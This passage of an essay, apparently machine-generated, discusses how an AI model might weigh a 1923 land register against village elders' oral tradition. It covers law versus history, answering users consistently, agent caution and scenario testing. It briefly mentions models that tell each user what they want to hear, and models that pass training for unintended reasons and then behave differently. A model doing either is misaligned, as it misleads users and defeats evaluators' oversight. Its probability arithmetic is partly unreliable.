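A model will seldom have information about how a particular office worked in 1923. It may produce a guess or a fluent justification for a bias it already had, and the user would struggle to tell either from an answer based on evidence. The model can reduce this problem by stating what the probability depends on instead of giving a single number. It could answer that a sale is very likely if registrars questioned the sellers, but only slightly more likely than not if they accepted thumbprints without questions. A historian can then look for evidence of what the registrars did.

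### Defer to the community on its own customs

Suppose the elders add that, by custom, nobody could sell pasture unless every family agreed. A model that follows this rule accepts their statement of the custom. The villagers are the people most likely to know it, and a rule is a custom partly because the community treats it as binding. Outsiders such as Edward Curr are often poor judges of such rules.

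The rule doesn't extend to whether the families agreed to the sale in 1923, because people don't become authorities on an event just because their great-grandparents were involved. A model that deferred to the elders on this too would have to deny the sale regardless of what the company's letters or a neighbouring village's account showed. Even on custom, the elders know today's practice best, and the practice in 1923 may have been different.

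The four rules would produce answers like these:

| Rule | Answer to "Did the village sell the land in 1923?" |
|---|---|
| Trust official records by default | Yes. The register records a sale to the company. |
| Present both accounts without ranking | The register records a sale. The elders describe a ten-year lease. |
| Weigh reliability (registrars accepted thumbprints) | Perhaps. A sale is slightly more likely than not, but the entry is weak evidence that the headman understood it. |
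| Defer on custom | The headman could not sell without every family's agreement. Whether they agreed is a separate question. |

Weighing the reliability of each account is the best rule for finding out what happened. Deferring to oral testimony suits questions about what the custom is. Presenting both accounts without ranking them is reasonable when the model has no information about how the register was kept or how the elders learned their story, as long as its answer includes that caveat. Trusting the register is right for questions of legal ownership where the law makes the entry decisive.

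### Legal ownership, history and justice

A user who asks about the sale may want to know who owns the pasture now, or who should own it. A model can easily answer one of these questions with evidence about another.

The family that farms the pasture is its legal owner unless a court corrects the register. The model can say this confidently even if it doubts the village ever agreed to a sale. It should also name the country, because customary title can survive a register entry in some legal systems, and mention any deadline for asking a court to correct the register.

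Both sides could be right about what happened in 1923. The headman may have agreed to a sale that custom didn't allow him to make. The register would then correctly record what he did, even though the villagers are also right that the village never sold. A model that only tries to determine which account is true would miss this possibility. The treaty text and the elders in *Re Paulette* could both have been right in a similar way.

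Even if the evidence clearly shows that the village never sold the land, the family bought it in good faith and may have farmed it for sixty years. Some people would return the land, others would pay the village compensation, and others would restore its grazing rights but leave the title with the family. The choice depends on how much weight a person gives to an old wrong compared with the interests of people who had no part in it, and neither the register nor the oral tradition can settle that.

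Askell and colleagues want Claude, by default, not to share its opinions on contested political topics. That is sensible when the question is whether the village should get its land back. But it doesn't justify refusing to assess whether the sale took place, because they also ask for factual accuracy on politically sensitive topics.

### A student, a villager and a land officer

The probability that the sale happened doesn't depend on who is asking. If a model told the villager that the sale probably never happened and the land officer that it probably did, it would be telling each of them what they wanted to hear. The villager might add new evidence, such as a grandmother's account of seeing the company's first payment, but the officer should get the same answer if he or she supplies the same evidence.

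What should change is the information around the estimate:

| User | What to put first | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Student writing an essay | Both accounts and how likely the sale is | Who made each account, why, and the different things "sold" could mean |
| Villager | The legal position and any deadline | How to get a copy of the entry, record each elder separately and find a lawyer independent of the land office |
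| Land officer | What each source can and can't establish | Which people to interview, which other records to check, and advice not to evict anyone because of a model's answer |

Askell and colleagues want Claude to volunteer information that a user would probably want. The villager may ask only about 1923, but a deadline next month matters more to them than another paragraph of history. It is often unclear which of these people is asking, since, as OpenAI notes, a model has access only to the current interaction and rarely to the user's full situation. When the user's purpose isn't clear, a short answer to each of the three questions about history, law and justice would serve them fairly well, whichever one is asking.

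The officer's case is riskier if the model works as an agent that can edit the register. OpenAI advises agents to favour reversible steps and minimise irreversible ones. An agent could add a note that the village disputes the entry, which someone can later remove. Transferring the title could lead to a resale or an eviction before anyone reviewed the decision.

A land ministry might also build its own chatbot on one of these models. Askell and colleagues allow organisations that build on Claude to restrict its topics, so a ministry could limit a chatbot to reading out register entries, but it could not make Claude give users false information that could deceive them. If the chatbot had information about the village's claim and told the user that nobody disputed the land, it would break that rule. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a developer's instructions above a user's and lets an explicit instruction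 override its default of objectivity, so that default protects the villager against the ministry less than the rule against deception does.

### What a model can't check

A judge can ask an elder how she learned about the lease, and the company's lawyer can cross-examine her. A model usually gets her account from someone else. It can ask the user who told her, whether that person was there, and whether other families tell the same story, which covers some of Vansina's tests. It should accept that the user may not know, and it shouldn't press for a story that the community restricts. The model can't question the registrar of 1923 either, so it should also ask who wrote the entry, who interpreted for the headman, and whether the company paid the price.

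Anyone can also type that their elders deny a sale. Suppose that users report such a tradition 90% of the time when the village has one and 20% of the time when it doesn't. The chance of a report is then:

**without a sale: 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.76**

**with a sale: 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.48**

The likelihood ratio for a sale rises from 0.5 to about 0.63, which raises the probability of a sale from 60% to 65% in the district where registrars accepted thumbprints without questions. The risk of invention weakens the report but doesn't make it worthless. A user can invent a register entry just as easily, so the advantage of an official record depends on someone checking the archive, which a model hasn't done if it has only read an entry the user pasted into the prompt.

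How much proof a model should require depends on the consequences of its answer. Askell and colleagues suggest imagining 1,000 users who send the same message, because a model's way of responding works like a policy applied to all of them. Suppose 1,000 users write that their elders deny a recorded sale, and 50 of these users are lying. Explaining how to apply for a correction helps the other 950 and does little harm, since a court will still test each claim. Transferring land on the users' word alone would also give land to the 50 who lied.

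"The village says" can also hide a disagreement. The headman's descendants may say that he leased the pasture, while another family says that he sold it and kept the money. Women who gathered firewood there may remember a boundary that the men don't mention. A model should report who gave each account and what they stood to gain, and it shouldn't treat the disagreement as proof that the tradition is false. Official records can also conflict. A tax roll showing that villagers kept paying tax on the pasture until 1940 would cast doubt on the sale.

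Publishing a rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it. OpenAI says the Spec is partly a target, and acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. It checks its models with a set of short scenarios, and the 1923 dispute could be one of them. Testers would keep the entry and the elders' account the same and change only the description of how registrars worked. A model that weighs reliability should become much less confident that the sale took place when the description makes the registrars seem less reliable, while one that trusts records by default would give the same answer each time. Testers would need to repeat the test after every change to the model's instructions, since one cautious sentence made GPT-5.6 Luna ignore far more reports in the urn game.
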